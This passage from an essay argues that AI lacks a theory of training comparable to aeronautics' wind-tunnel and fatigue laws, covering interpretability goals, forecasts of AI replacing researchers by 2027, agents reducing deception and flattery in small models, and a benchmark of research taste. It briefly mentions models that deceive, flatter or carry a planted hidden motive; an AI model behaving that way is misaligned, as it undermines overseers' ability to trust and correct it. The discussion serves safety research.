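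The Wright brothers are a weaker example of technology without theory than they first appear. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than the published tables predicted, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wing shapes. They found that engineers had been using a constant in the lift formula that was about 50 percent too high. They made most of their measurements, and learned to control an aircraft with kites and gliders, before they took the most dangerous step of adding an engine.

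AI developers could use small models the way aeronautical engineers use scale models in wind tunnels, but only if the results hold for large models. The Reynolds number helps engineers judge whether their results will hold at full size. µP plays a similar role for learning rates, but AI developers have nothing comparable for deception or recklessness.

### How soon a theory might come

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory of training to solve within the next decade, by about 2036. The problems include calculating the exponents of scaling laws in advance, describing the structure of natural data, and defining what a feature is. Simon and colleagues note that major sciences have usually needed several decades, and they expect building up to language models to take considerable time. Solving all ten problems would still not produce a list of the ways a model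 can come to lie. So 2036 is an optimistic estimate for the foundations of a theory of parts, and the theory itself would take longer.

Dario Amodei set a nearer target for interpretability in "The Urgency of Interpretability" (April 2025), which said Anthropic aimed to have tools that could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. As of early December 2026, that deadline is a few weeks away if it means the start of 2027, or about a year away if it means the end. Anthropic's published results, such as its auditor's low success rate in finding a planted motive, are well short of the goal. Even a tool that detected most problems would not necessarily explain them.

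Meanwhile, forecasts of powerful AI have moved earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) that all the update's forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Before this update, even the forecaster with the earliest estimate gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Such a large shift in one update shows that the estimates are uncertain, and the main evidence for it is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at a single company. But even if the forecast is several years too early, such an AI would still arrive before 2036.

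### AI as the researcher

The two dates are linked, because AI that can do AI research might also work out the theory. Simon and colleagues doubt that it will suddenly do so alone, and expect the breakthroughs to come from human scientists who use AI or work alongside it. Their view is plausible if AI remains a capable assistant for many years, but less so if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027.

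The evidence so far varies with the kind of research. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026), in "Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures", had AI agents work as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and flattery, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Somebody had already defined each failure and found a way to score it, so an agent could try a method, look at the score and try again.

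AI models have done much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In "TASTE" (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. For 92 independent pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{92}} \approx 0.05$$

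so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent, and 50 percent is what guessing would achieve. Newer models did not improve on this. In a rerun by Sarah Wang (November 2026), "GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...", two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

The results suggest that AI will speed up some parts of a theory more than others. AI agents could test thousands of formulas for the exponents of scaling laws, because each formula can be checked against measurements. A definition of a feature is harder to score, because researchers would first have to agree on what it should achieve. Griffith, Irwin and Paris each made progress by choosing a better quantity to study, and they could not have used any existing score to choose it. However, TASTE measures agreement with experts, who often disagree with each other, and an AI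 without good taste might still find a useful quantity by trying a great many.

People would also have to decide whether to trust a theory that AI had produced, particularly if it concerned the safety of similar AI systems. They could test its predictions, as engineers did with the Paris law, even if they could not have discovered the theory themselves, but testing takes time. Simon and colleagues argue that people need a theory they can understand to oversee AI, and that remains true whoever discovers it.

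A temporary gap in theory can therefore still close too late to help the people who first need the theory. This happened with the first Comets, which carried passengers for less than two years. Engineers had the Paris law nine years after the Naples crash. By then manufacturers had stopped using the Comet's alloy, and according to Withey nobody had tested it in the way the new methods required. The theory protected passengers on later aircraft, and a theory of networks that arrived in 2036 could do the same for users of later models. But if AI can replace its own developers by 2027, people will have to decide how far to trust it about nine years before they have that theory.
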